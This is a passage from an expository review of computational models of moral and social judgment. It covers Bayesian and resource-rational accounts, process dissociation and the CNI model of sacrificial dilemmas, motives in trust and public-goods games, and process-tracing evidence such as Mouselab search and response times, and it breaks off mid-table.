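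*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) made this charge against Bayesian psychology in general. Bowers and Davis argued that modelers can change priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that the models become unfalsifiable, and that the models rarely predict better than non-Bayesian ones. Matt Jones and Bradley Love had argued in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) that modelers usually assumed what people's environments were like instead of measuring them, ignored data on mental processes, and rarely compared several Bayesian models of the same task. Jones and Love wanted modelers to keep the models but combine them with theories of the representations and algorithms people use.

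In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them, and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives.

The charge of unfalsifiability applies to a prior chosen after the fact, but once the modeler fixes the prior, the model can fail. Suppose the rescue crew succeeds in three of four further drills. The respondent who first said 50% should now say 58%, and the one who said 90% should say about 88%. If the first respondent still says 50%, either that prior was wrong or the respondent is not updating as the model requires. A modeler could also ask people beforehand how often they think rescue crews succeed.

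The dispute also concerned the reason a computational-level account is supposed to give for people's behavior. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) said it was not always clear that the purpose-based explanation amounted to more than the statement that people perform nearly optimally. The fact that a respondent's estimates are close to the best possible explains why people estimate that way only if changing something about the task, such as the penalty for mistakes, would have changed the estimates.

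In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love (2011) found that some of their critics held both that all Bayesian models have a basis in mechanism and that researchers should evaluate them only at the computational level. Jones and Love were right to call this contradictory, because someone who claims that people carry out certain steps has to accept evidence about those steps.

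### Adding the cost of thinking

*Resource-rational analysis* connects the two levels by treating thinking as something that costs time and effort. Instead of asking only what the best answer is, the modeler asks which algorithm a person would do best to use, given those costs. The best algorithm h is the one with the largest value of

expected benefit of using h − cost of using h

*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews work that applies this idea to moral judgment. In one set of experiments, a stranger offers someone money to paint a neighbor's house without the neighbor's permission. A person judging this case could apply the rule that only owners may alter their property. Or they could use *virtual bargaining*, working out what the neighbor would agree to, perhaps in return for a share of the money.

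Suppose, using invented numbers, that virtual bargaining leads to the right verdict 95% of the time and the rule 80% of the time, and that avoiding the extra thought is worth $30 to the person. If a wrong verdict costs S dollars, bargaining is worthwhile when 0.15 × S is more than 30, or when S is above $200. People should therefore follow the rule when little is at stake and think about the bargain when a lot is. A computational-level account that specifies only the right verdict would not predict this change of method. Trujillo and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to people's judgments, and Le Pargneux reports that about a third of participants switched methods in this way. Another third always used virtual bargaining, and the rest always followed the rule.

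Under this model, choices provide some evidence about mechanism, but only if the researcher can estimate the cost of thinking independently. Otherwise, if people switched at $400 instead, the modeler could fit the result by setting the cost of the extra thought at $60, just as a modeler could by choosing a suitable prior. One check would be to put people under time pressure, which should raise the stakes at which they begin to bargain.

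Even strong evidence for a switch would leave much unknown about the steps people follow. Le Pargneux says it is unclear whether people in these experiments ever imagine offers and counteroffers. They may go straight to a likely outcome, such as an even split, and so behave as if they had negotiated.

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) try to specify what determines the resources that moral thinking requires. They represent a moral problem as a network of people or other entities who affect one another. The *breadth* of someone's reasoning is the number of entities and links they represent, and its *depth* is how many steps ahead they follow the consequences. Limited resources force a trade-off between the two. If each of the 20 vacationers affects every other, representing them all separately gives a breadth of 400 (20 people and 380 one-way links). Representing them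 as one group reduces the breadth to 2 (the group and its effect on itself).

In this framework, a person who groups people together must treat them all alike, so the only options are to let everyone use the hook or no one. Universalization compares these same two options, which could explain why people would universalize instead of tracing what each vacationer will do. But the same calculation would make many other crude rules look efficient too, so universalization's efficiency is only weak evidence that people use it.

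### As-if models in economics

Economists have long defended a position like Hoffman's, that a model can be useful without describing what happens in anyone's head. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage wrote that under expected-utility theory people behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities, whether or not they actually do. They compared such people to an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion. In 1953 Friedman extended the argument to economic models in general, saying they should be judged by their predictions and not by the realism of their assumptions. Someone who offers an *as-if model* in this sense makes only the prediction claim.

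With the usual balls, the equations fit a billiard player who calculates and one who relies on practice equally well. If someone replaces the balls with heavier ones, the player who calculates needs only the new weight to adjust, while the other will miss for a while. So even a researcher who cares only about prediction has a reason to care about mechanism when conditions are going to change.

An as-if model can fit judgments better without describing the process that produces them. Prospect theory fits many risky choices better than expected-utility theory, but as a description of thinking, its formula would still require people to weight every outcome and add up the results. Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2010 that behavioral economics therefore relies on as-if arguments as much as the theory it criticizes. They favor heuristics, but a heuristic can be an as-if model too. The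 relative-difference rule requires people to subtract, average and divide, and there is little reason to think most people do that for each pair of options.

In 2016, the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List argued against behaviorism, the view that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. They argued that preferences are mental states, and that choices are evidence of them just as observable effects are evidence of electrons. Their main reason is that the best theories of economic behavior use preferences to explain choices, so we should accept that preferences are real until better theories do without them.

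This does not conflict with Friedman and Savage's denial that people calculate expected utilities, because someone can prefer plan A without calculating them. But it requires more of a preference than a representation theorem can establish. If a preference is a mental state that helps cause choices, it should have other effects as well. A person who prefers plan A might be disappointed to hear it was canceled, or might try to keep it available. A utility function fitted only to choices gives no evidence about these other effects.

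### Does an explanation need real parts?

The philosophers of neuroscience David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or properties of the mechanism behind it, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those things. By this standard, the universalization formula predicts judgments about John but does not yet explain them, because nobody has identified what in the brain corresponds to U(n) or to the comparison with U(0).

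Weiskopf defends *functional analysis*, a kind of explanation that does not need such parts. As the philosopher Robert Cummins described it in 1983, a researcher explains one of a person's abilities by breaking it down into simpler abilities that the person has. For instance, a child's ability to do long division consists of being able to copy numbers, multiply, add and so on, in the right order. The researcher needs separate evidence that the child has each simpler ability, but does not have to say which parts of the brain are involved.

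Mechanists object, as Weiskopf reconstructs their view, that without real parts we cannot distinguish a "how-possibly" model, which is a guess about what might produce the behavior, from a "how-actually" model, which describes what does produce it. Weiskopf answers that the two differ in their evidence. A guess may be accurate, but it remains a guess until it has support that its rivals lack. Researchers can collect such support for an analysis into abilities as well as for an analysis into parts.

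Universalization consists of estimating how many people want to act, predicting what would happen if they all did, and comparing that with what would happen if nobody did. Researchers can test each part separately. For example, someone who cannot foresee that the fish would die out has no reason based on universalization to condemn John. If they condemn him anyway, they must be judging him in some other way.

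Weiskopf seems right that a finding of this kind would help to explain the judgments, even if we knew nothing about the brain. It would also count against some algorithms, such as recalling a rule about fishing hooks. But the evidence comes from the separate abilities, not from how closely the formula fits the final judgments. The mechanists and Weiskopf agree on that point, since Weiskopf also accepts that a model can describe and predict without explaining.

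How much a good fit supports therefore depends on the level of the claim. At the computational level, it supports a function over the range of cases where rival functions predict different judgments. The two thresholds and the tour boat provided stronger evidence for universalization than thousands of extra judgments about the original lake could have. A claim about why the function suits its task needs evidence about the task, or about what people do when the task changes. At the algorithmic level, the same judgments rule out any procedure that ignores either the number of interested people or the threshold, at least for the participants whose answers varied with both. They do not distinguish between procedures that use both, such as counting, imagining the lake and imagining a negotiation. At the implementation level, they support almost nothing, because any physical system that could carry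 out one of these procedures would give the same answers.

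## How have experiments separated rival explanations of moral and social choices?

Changing the lake in the fishing story helped show why people objected to John's hook. Researchers have used the same approach to study why people approve of a sacrifice that saves more lives, repay someone's trust, and give money to a group. In each case, they looked for a situation in which rival explanations predict different choices. These experiments ruled out some explanations, but critics have questioned the experiments' assumptions.

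### Killing one to save five

Most people refuse to push the heavy man off the footbridge. Psychologists usually call the minority's approval "utilitarian", after the theory that people should do whatever produces the most total welfare, counting everyone equally. They call refusal "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. Someone might approve out of concern for the greater good, as the label "utilitarian" suggests, or because the thought of killing a stranger doesn't bother them much.

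In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas of this kind and personality questionnaires. Approval of the sacrifice correlated .38 with psychopathy (here meaning callousness, low empathy and thrill-seeking in ordinary people), .35 with a cynical and manipulative outlook, and .21 with a sense that life is meaningless. These correlations remained after Bartels and Pizarro controlled for gender and the wish to make a good impression. Earlier studies had found that more deliberative thinkers also approve more often, so people seem to reach the same answer in at least two ways.

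A correlation of .38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in approval. Most people who approve could still be thinking of the five who would live. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, reasoned that if so, they should show more concern for the greater good in other situations too. Four online studies looked for it:

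- Among 194 people, those who approved of more sacrifices were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as padding an expense account (a correlation of .25).
- Among 283 people, those who approved more said they would give slightly less of an imaginary $100 bonus to a charity for people in poor countries (−.12). They also identified no more with humanity as a whole.
- Among 190 people, approval was unrelated to the belief that rich people should help those in poor countries and make sacrifices for future generations.
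- Among 232 people, approval was unrelated to putting the greater good ahead of oneself, one's family or one's country, even when the story made clear which choice would do more good.

With 232 people in the last study, a true correlation above about .17 between the two sets of answers is unlikely, so any link is probably weak. The study also offered participants a real bonus of up to $1, which they could keep or donate. Donations were unrelated to approval of the sacrifices, but they were also unrelated to the answers about the greater good. Either the sum was too small to reveal anyone's values, or people's stated concern doesn't carry over to what they do.

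These results count against treating approval of a sacrifice as a measure of concern for the greater good. They are weaker evidence that approval usually comes from callousness. Psychopathy was unrelated to approval in the third study, and an average near zero could hide a mix of people who approve out of concern and people who approve out of indifference. Kahane and colleagues still found no link between approval and concern after adjusting for psychopathy, but that adjustment depends on how well the questionnaire measures psychopathy. A later paper, *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, treats willingness to cause harm and impartial concern for others as two separate dimensions of utilitarian thinking.

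### Process dissociation

A single answer to the footbridge case can't show which of the two dimensions produced it. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) tried to measure two inclinations separately by adding a second version of each dilemma. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes one standard dilemma, in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers who will murder them if a baby cries, and someone could save them by smothering the baby. This version is *incongruent*, because concern for outcomes favors smothering the baby and aversion to harm opposes it. In the second version, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labor, so both considerations oppose smothering the baby and the dilemma is *congruent*.

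Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes decides a respondent's answer. If it doesn't, let D be the probability that aversion to harm decides. If neither does, the respondent accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma, the respondent rejects the harm if either inclination takes effect:

P(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

In an incongruent dilemma, concern for outcomes leads to acceptance, so the respondent rejects the harm only if that concern fails to decide and aversion to harm does:

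P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

and dividing the second equation by 1 − U gives

D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Carla and Dan each reject the harm in half of the incongruent dilemmas. A researcher who used only those dilemmas would think them equally utilitarian. But Carla rejects the harm in 90% of the congruent dilemmas and Dan in 60% (these people are invented):

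| | Rejects, incongruent | Rejects, congruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 50% | 90% | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 |
| Dan | 50% | 60% | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 |

On this analysis, Carla cares more about outcomes than Dan does and is also more averse to harm. These two differences cancel out in the standard dilemmas.

With two unknowns and two observed percentages, the equations nearly always have a solution, so a good fit is not evidence that they are right. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed one parameter and left the other alone. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task reduced U but not D, and that a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised D but not U. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* later reported that D was 0.84 standard deviations higher when the person sacrificed was innocent than when they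 were guilty, while U hardly changed. Conway also applied the method to the traits that Bartels and Pizarro had studied, in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*. People with more antisocial traits had a lower D but not a higher U, which supports the explanation that they are less averse to harm.

The equations assume that aversion to harm matters only when concern for outcomes doesn't determine the answer. Suppose instead that aversion to harm comes first. Then people reject the harm in incongruent dilemmas with probability D, and in congruent ones with probability D + (1 − D)U. Carla and Dan now have the same D, 0.5, while U is 0.8 for Carla and 0.2 for Dan. Both versions reproduce the answers exactly, but Carla and Dan differ in their aversion to harm only in the original version.

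The scores also have more practical problems. Conway and Gawronski had taken the strong correlations of U and D with answers on the standard dilemmas as support for the method. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, found much the same correlations in randomly generated answers, because U, D and the score on the standard dilemmas are all calculated from overlapping data. They also surveyed 1,010 people and found the scores too unreliable to measure differences between individuals well. One reason may be that the method counts every dilemma equally, whether it is about choosing whom to hit with a car or killing the young Hitler to prevent the Second World War. Kunnari and colleagues did not dispute most of the findings from group averages, in which individual errors can cancel out.

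### The CNI model and its critics

In most of these dilemmas, accepting the harm also means taking action, so someone who dislikes intervening in anything will seem averse to harm. In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, Gawronski, Conway and three others therefore proposed a model with three parameters: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

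The *CNI model* needs four versions of each dilemma. In an example from Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, the respondent directs a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the director could give the student a medicine that would stop the virus from spreading but kill the student. In the other two, the director could save the student's life by sending them home for treatment, at the risk of spreading the virus. The virus is either deadly to children and old people or causes only stomach cramps. Here is how often an invented respondent might act over many such dilemmas:

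| Action | Virus is deadly | Virus causes cramps |
|---|---|---|
| Give the medicine that kills the student | 50% | 20% |
| Send the student home for treatment | 50% | 80% |

The model assumes that consequences determine the answer with probability C. If they don't, the norm determines it with probability N, which means not killing the student in the top row and saving the student in the bottom row. If neither does, the respondent does nothing with probability I. C is therefore the effect of the virus on the answers, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In the two cases where acting would do more harm than good, the 20% in the top row and the 50% in the bottom row differ by 0.3 because of the norm. This difference equals (1 − C)N, so N is 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. I is then 0.5, which means no preference between acting and doing nothing.

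Unlike the process-dissociation equations, this model can fail to fit, because it requires the virus to make the same difference in both rows. Gawronski and Ng report that it has fitted adequately in all but a few studies. But a model in which norms come before consequences has the same requirement, so good fit can't show which order is right. For this respondent, the reordered model gives an N of 0.3 and a C of 0.43, so the respondent now seems more sensitive to consequences than to norms.

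Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants. People higher in psychopathy scored lower on all three parameters. On this analysis, they approve of pushing the man because they care less about norms and are readier to act, even though they also care less about the consequences.

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, rejected the CNI model, criticizing its concepts and dilemmas and arguing that its findings depended on how researchers specified it. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, defended it on all three points. Baron and Goodwin (2021) then pressed an objection to the congruent dilemmas, in which norms and consequences favor the same answer. The method works only if many people give the opposite answer. They called such answers "perverse" and argued that people give them mainly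 because the stories are ambiguous.

A respondent might think that a virus causing severe cramps would probably kill some frail patients, and so give the medicine to save lives. The model would count this choice as insensitivity to consequences. If people high in psychopathy interpret such stories differently than others do, their low scores could reflect how they interpret the stories rather than what they value.

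Perverse answers are common. In *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (2025), the average process-dissociation scores were 0.19 for U and 0.47 for D. A person with those scores would accept a harmful action in 43% of the dilemmas where the action both violates a norm and does more harm than good. A researcher could test Baron and Goodwin's explanation by asking respondents what they expect to happen after each choice.

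Gawronski and Ng say that the parameters describe patterns in people's answers, not mental processes. This makes the model easier to defend, but it means that a high C does not show that someone weighed costs and benefits. Evidence from behavior outside the dilemmas is mixed. In one pair of studies, people predicted 70 coin flips and could lie about how often they were right. Those with a higher N lied less, whether the reward went to them or to charity. The studies found no support for the expectation that people with a higher C would lie more for charity because each lie earned it ten cents.

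### Guilt or dislike of inequality

People repay trust even when they will never meet the other person again. In a *trust game*, an investor has 10 tokens and sends some to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount by four, and the trustee decides how much to return. Trustees commonly return about half. They may want both players to end up with the same amount, or they may want to avoid the guilt of returning less than the investor expects. If the investor sends all 10 tokens, either motive could lead the trustee to return 20, because 20 is an equal split and is probably what the investor expects.

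van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated the two motives by giving the trustee information that the investor lacked. The investor always believed that the multiplier was four. In fact it was two in a quarter of the rounds and six in another quarter, and the trustee knew both the true multiplier and what the investor believed. If the investor sends all 10 tokens, and self-interest plays no part except to break ties, trustees with different motives should return these amounts:

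| True multiplier | Trustee receives | Avoids guilt | Avoids inequality | Takes the cheaper of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

van Baar and colleagues call the last column "moral opportunism". The trustee always follows a moral principle, but picks the one that costs less. A greedy trustee would return nothing in any round.

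To describe mixtures of these motives, van Baar and colleagues used one utility function. Let I be the investment, M the true multiplier and S the amount the trustee returns. The trustee's payoff, as a share of what they received, is

π = (IM − S) / IM

Guilt depends on how far S falls from the amount the investor expects, which the model sets at half of what the investor thinks the trustee has, or 2I:

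guilt = [(2I − S) / 4I]²

Inequality depends on how far the trustee's share of all the tokens, including those the investor kept, is from one half:

inequality = [(IM − S) / (10 − I + IM) − ½]²

The trustee chooses the S that maximizes

U = Θπ − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequality − Φ)

Here Θ is the weight on the trustee's own payoff. When Φ is 0, only the smaller of guilt and inequality counts, which produces opportunism. The trustee consistently avoids guilt if Φ is negative enough, and inequality if it is positive enough.

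Fifty-seven students in the Netherlands played 80 rounds as trustees in a brain scanner. Based on their fitted parameters, 24 mainly avoided inequality, 21 were opportunists, 7 were greedy and only 5 mainly avoided guilt. A second sample of 102 people divided similarly. A follow-up, *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, reports that about 40% avoided inequality, 40% were opportunistic and 10% avoided guilt. These three groups would have looked much the same in an ordinary trust game, and a researcher could have described all of them as avoiding guilt.

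The combined model also predicted held-out choices well, explaining 86% of the variation on average. But the comparison between the three multipliers provides most of the evidence, because it shows the difference without any model fitting. A trustee who returns 20 tokens whether they have 20, 40 or 60 is clearly not trying to equalize the payoffs.

It is less clear that such a trustee feels guilty. The five "guilt-averse" participants scored no higher than the others on a questionnaire about proneness to guilt, although five people are too few to reveal a modest difference. They might simply have followed the rule "return twice what the investor sent". A separate task provided better support for the inequality group, who gave more weight to other people's payoffs than the greedy or opportunistic groups did.

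Opportunism has a simpler explanation too. A trustee could return half of what they have or half of what the investor thinks they have, whichever is less. This rule produces every number in the last column of the table without switching between avoiding guilt and avoiding inequality. van Baar and colleagues recognized that opportunists might resemble the other two groups only in their choices, so they used the brain recordings to look for a switch.

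The formulas also agree less closely at a multiplier of four than the table suggests. If the investor sends only 5 tokens, avoiding guilt means returning 10, but equal final payoffs require returning 7.5, because the investor kept 5. In the experiment, the three groups did not return significantly different amounts at this multiplier, though the result was close to the usual cutoff (p = .084). This doesn't affect the evidence from the other two multipliers, but it matters for comparisons of brain activity that assume identical choices.

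### Kindness or confusion

Guilt and dislike of inequality are both social motives, but in *public-goods games* researchers disagree about whether much of the apparent generosity has a social motive at all. In a common version, four players each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each contributed token therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them.

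A player who wants only to earn money should contribute nothing, whatever the others do. Yet players often begin by contributing about half of their tokens and give less in later rounds. Many also contribute more when others do. Some economists attribute this to *social preferences*, meaning that people care about others' payoffs or about fairness. They call these players conditional cooperators and say that they want to do their fair share. The rival explanation is that many players misunderstand the game and think that contributing, or matching what others contribute, will earn them more.

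Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West compared these explanations in 2013 by hiding the other players from some participants. One group played the usual game. Another group, who didn't know that their choices benefited anyone, put money into a "black box" that returned an amount calculated by a formula. The two groups contributed similar amounts. A third group, who received extra information about how contributions benefited the other players, contributed less.

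In 2016, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people play a game with computers and told them their partners were computers. They fell into the same types as in games with people, including "conditional cooperators" who gave more when the computers gave more. Those who misunderstood how to maximize their earnings tended to contribute more, and some people misunderstood even after answering the standard test questions correctly. No one can be fair or kind to a computer in the sense that the theory requires, so a choice pattern that appears with computers isn't by itself evidence of social preferences.

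The results don't prove that confusion explains contributions to other people, because similar contributions can have different causes. Assuming a shared cause would be another inference from good fit to mechanism. People facing a black box can find out what it does only by putting money in, which gives them a reason to contribute that players of the ordinary game lack. People playing with computers may also follow habits of cooperation learned with humans. The drop in contributions when people saw how others benefited is harder to reconcile with simple altruism. But the information might also have made contributors notice that others were doing better by giving less, which people who care about fairness could well object to.

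Defenders of social preferences have instead tried to remove the confusion. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues gave participants more training and asked them directly whether they knew which choice would earn them the most. Participants then contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and they divided into different types. Wang and colleagues suggested that people still gave to computers mainly because of social norms.

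Comparing play with humans and play with computers shows how much the presence of other people adds to cooperation, provided that participants are equally confused in both games. Andreoni estimated in 1995, with a different method, that about half of cooperation came from people who understood the game and chose to be kind. Kindness and confusion probably both play a part, and their shares likely depend on how well the experimenter explains the game. A researcher who fits a model of social preferences to contributions alone will mistake contributions made out of confusion for kindness.

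### Several motives at once

*Inferring Hidden Motives* used a simple game in which one person chooses between two pairs of payoffs, each with one payoff for themselves and one for a passive stranger. The researchers drew each of the four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games. In some of them, generosity and dislike of inequality predict different choices. For example, if the options are 3 for each person or 3 for the chooser and 5 for the stranger, a generous person would choose the second, but someone who dislikes having less than the stranger would choose the first. If each pair had the same total, giving more to a poorer stranger would always reduce the gap between them, so both motives would predict the same choice.

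One of the utility functions in the paper gives each motive its own weight. If x is the chooser's payoff and y is the stranger's, then

U = Vx^γ + Wy^γ − α × max(y − x, 0)^γ − β × max(x − y, 0)^γ

V is self-interest, W is altruism, α is envy (dislike of being behind) and β is guilt (dislike of being ahead). The exponent γ controls whether large payoffs and gaps count more or less than proportionally.

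The exponent turns out to be crucial. If γ is 1, no set of choices can separate the four motives. Consider two people (the weights are invented):

| | Self-interest | Altruism | Envy | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Farid | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For 4 tokens to the chooser and 1 to the stranger, Erin's utility is 3.6 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 3.1, and Farid's is 3.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 3.1. With the payoffs reversed, both utilities are 0.7. They also match for every other pair of payoffs, because Farid's smaller self-interest and greater altruism exactly offset the differences in envy and guilt. When γ is not 1, the terms no longer cancel, and choices can distinguish the two people. But the researcher then needs the right curve, because an error in its shape could look like a difference in motives.

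The researchers compared 526 utility functions and selected one with seven parameters. In it, sensitivity to other people's payoffs and to inequality grows more than proportionally. Most people gave a stranger's payoff a positive weight, but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual finding. Earlier studies could have found the opposite because they used fewer kinds of games or had no separate term for altruism.

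A weight of one ninth on strangers' payoffs would not explain contributions to the shared fund. Ignoring the curvature, a contributor loses 0.6 tokens and values the others' gain at 1.2 / 9, or about 0.13. Someone with these preferences might still contribute because they dislike being ahead of people who have already given. To test this, a researcher could estimate each person's weights from choices between payoffs, then use them without refitting to predict what the same person contributes with humans and with computers.

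## What do response times, eye movements and brain recordings add?

*Process data*, such as response times, eye movements and brain activity recorded while a person is deciding, can sometimes distinguish mechanisms that always lead to the same choice. People who reach the same answer by different steps may take different amounts of time or look at the information in a different order.

In the earlier choice between a 0.6 chance of saving 100 people and a 0.5 chance of saving 150, the products of probability and number saved are 60 and 75. In the second pair, where the 0.6 becomes 0.9, the products are 90 and 75, so the gap is 15 both times. The sums of the logarithms differ by 0.22 in the first pair and 0.18 in the second. If people take longer to compare numbers that are closer together, someone who multiplies should be equally quick on both pairs, while someone who adds logarithms should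 be slower on the second.

The test depends on that assumption about speed. If response time depends on the ratio of the products rather than the gap between them, the multiplier will also be slower on the second pair, because 75 is 1.25 times 60 but 90 is only 1.2 times 75. A claim about how the steps of a mechanism affect a measurement is called a *linking assumption*, and each kind of process data needs its own.

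Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, argue that a theory of thinking predicts nothing about brain scans until someone adds a claim about how its steps appear in the brain. They compare this to the claims that psychologists already add to predict behavior. One of their examples concerns the old dispute about mental images. The primary visual cortex encodes what people see in a picture-like layout, so if people also need this region to imagine a scene, they probably don't imagine it purely in abstract propositions. Anderson had hoped for physiological evidence of this kind, but this inference depends on the region working in much the same way when people imagine as when they see.

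### What people look at, and in what order

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people choose between gambles without weighing prizes against probabilities. For two gambles that each have two possible prizes, a person takes up to three steps:

1. Compare the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, choose the gamble with the better minimum.
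2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting those smallest prizes. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the largest prize.

A rescue plan saves nobody if it fails, so the first step never distinguishes between two plans. The other two steps are essentially the safety-first rule.

The priority heuristic has no adjustable parameters, yet it predicts some choices that expected-utility theory rules out. Most people prefer a sure 100 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of 100 million removed from both options, so someone who maximizes expected utility can't have both preferences. The heuristic predicts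 both. In the first pair, the minimums differ by 100 million, which is more than a tenth of the largest prize, so the person takes the sure amount. In the second, both minimums are zero and the chances of getting nothing differ by only one percentage point, so the person chooses the gamble with the larger prize.

*Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) reports that, across 260 problems, the heuristic predicted the majority's choice better than ten other heuristics and three models that weight and add. It also notes a later study in which cumulative prospect theory, a revised version of prospect theory, predicted individuals' choices better.

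The two kinds of model imply different ways of searching for information. Someone who follows the heuristic compares the gambles on one attribute at a time and may stop early, while someone who weights and adds has to combine each prize with its probability. Researchers often observe this search with Mouselab, a program that hides the numbers behind boxes on a screen and records which boxes a person opens and in what order.

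Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, found that the heuristic explained some of the variation in the attention people gave to prizes, but not why they so often moved between a prize and its probability. Pachur and colleagues counted 11 of the 28 tests in the direction the heuristic predicts, 3 in the opposite direction, and 14 that were not significant.

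The heuristic's inventors, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, answered in *Postscript* (2008) that people must read the problem before they can decide. Reading all eight numbers, one gamble after the other, already requires four moves between a prize and its probability. They added these to the moves made while choosing and calculated that such moves should make up 42% to 50% of the total under the heuristic and 57% under weighting and adding. Frequent moves of this kind are therefore only weak evidence against the heuristic. But the defense depends on a reading phase that, as they acknowledged, is hard to separate from the choice in Mouselab data.

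Pachur and colleagues, who included all three inventors, then compared these predictions with the searches of 40 students. The students chose between 24 pairs of gambles with similar expected values:

| Moves between boxes | Priority heuristic | Weighting and adding | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between a prize and its probability | 42–50% | 57% | 35–38% |
| Other moves within one gamble | 20–25% | 29% | 17–19% |
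| Between gambles, on the same attribute | 25–33% | 14% | 23–26% |

The heuristic was closer on every row, but about a fifth of the moves were of kinds that neither account predicts. The result therefore favors the heuristic over one rival but doesn't show that the students followed it.

The number of times students opened each box was less conclusive. Under the heuristic, problems that take more steps should require more openings, but the average fell slightly, from 13.2 for one-step problems to 11.9 for three-step problems. For ten predictions about how often students would open one kind of box compared with another, the results supported the heuristic in three cases, weighting and adding in two, and neither in five.

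Students opened the boxes with the largest prizes more often than either account predicts. But rules that put the largest prize first predicted their choices no better than chance, which is evidence against the idea that they cared most about those prizes. Pachur and colleagues found that students opened a pair of boxes more often when the amounts inside were further apart, and suggest that people can easily remember two similar amounts as one, but forget dissimilar amounts and have to look again. If so, the number of openings partly measures memory, and a researcher who treats it as a measure of importance has the wrong linking assumption.

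In a second experiment, the heuristic and cumulative prospect theory made opposite predictions for every pair of gambles. Prospect theory predicted 75% of choices when one gamble's expected value was five or six times the other's, but the heuristic predicted 62% when the expected values were about equal. Students also compared gambles attribute by attribute slightly more often on these harder pairs. The choices and the order of search both suggest that people change strategy with the difficulty of the problem, although how often they opened each kind of box did not change with difficulty.

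The order of search may also depend on the display. Other researchers had found much more searching within gambles, and Pachur and colleagues suspect this was because some of the screens in those earlier studies drew a line between the gambles or grouped each prize with its probability. Even clear evidence that people compare by attribute would not show what they do with the comparisons. For example, someone who adds up differences in logarithms also searches by attribute, but makes the same choices as someone who multiplies prize by probability.

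### Fast and slow generosity

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public-goods game gave more than people who took longer. They inferred that cooperation is intuitive and that selfishness comes from calculation. Their explanation was *dual-process*, meaning it involves two kinds of thinking. In *Rethinking fast and slow* (2016), Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues describe the first kind as processing that a stimulus triggers automatically, and the second as deliberate processing that relies on working memory and can override the first.

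Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that a fast choice need not be intuitive, even if intuitive choices are fast, because people also decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Suppose everyone uses a single process, gathering reasons for each option until one is far enough ahead. This takes longest when the options are close in value. If most people find giving money more attractive than keeping it, those who give will usually be quick because their choice is easy. The reverse holds if most people find keeping it more attractive.

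Krajbich and colleagues tested this by changing how much a contribution benefits the group. Each of 175 students made a decision at three levels of return, and the researchers divided them into a faster and a slower half at each level:

| Return to each of the four players per unit given | Average share given | Faster half gave | Slower half gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
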